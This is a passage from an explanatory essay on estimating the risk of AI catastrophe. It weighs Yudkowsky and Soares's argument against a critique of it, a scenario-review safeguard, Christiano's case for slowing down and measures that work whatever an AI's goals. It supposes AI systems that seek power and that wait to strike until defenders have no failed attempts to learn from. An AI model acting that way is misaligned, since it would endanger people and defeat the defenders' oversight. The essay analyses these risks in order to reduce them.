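People may also accept a story because it is vivid. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by methods like today's would have alien preferences and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that data could not refute this theory. Separate estimates of r, a and s are easier to test. For example, if capable systems consistently ignored chances to gain power that would help with their tasks, and did not know anyone was testing them, that would be evidence for a lower value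 of a.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest another safeguard. One team would write detailed scenarios, and independent insurance analysts would estimate the probability and cost of each, so the people who wrote a frightening scenario would not also decide how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to reduce both complacency and overreaction, but the analysts would still have to judge an AI system's aims without any past cases.

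### People who prevent disasters are agents too

People can also make the outcomes they want more likely, and nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, so any estimate of s has to allow for their opposition. Suppose the 0.6 in the higher estimate were an AI system's chance of success if nobody resisted. If people then stopped nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have worked, s would fall to 0.06 and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 16 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

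Defenders may have to succeed many times, because even a small chance of getting past them adds up over repeated attempts. They can limit this risk by learning from each failed attempt, as the owner with the improving locks did. But an AI system that can judge its own chances might wait until it was likely to succeed, and then defenders would have no failed attempts to learn from.

Preventing a catastrophe can also conflict with people's other aims. According to BetaKit, Christiano pointed out that companies and countries that hold back from using powerful AI face risks if others use it. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop quickly when it matters more. Slowing down could lower r by giving them time to find and correct unintended goals.

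Some defences work regardless of an AI system's goals. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic monitoring. These measures would make some routes to extinction harder for a hostile AI system and would also protect against accidents and threats from people.
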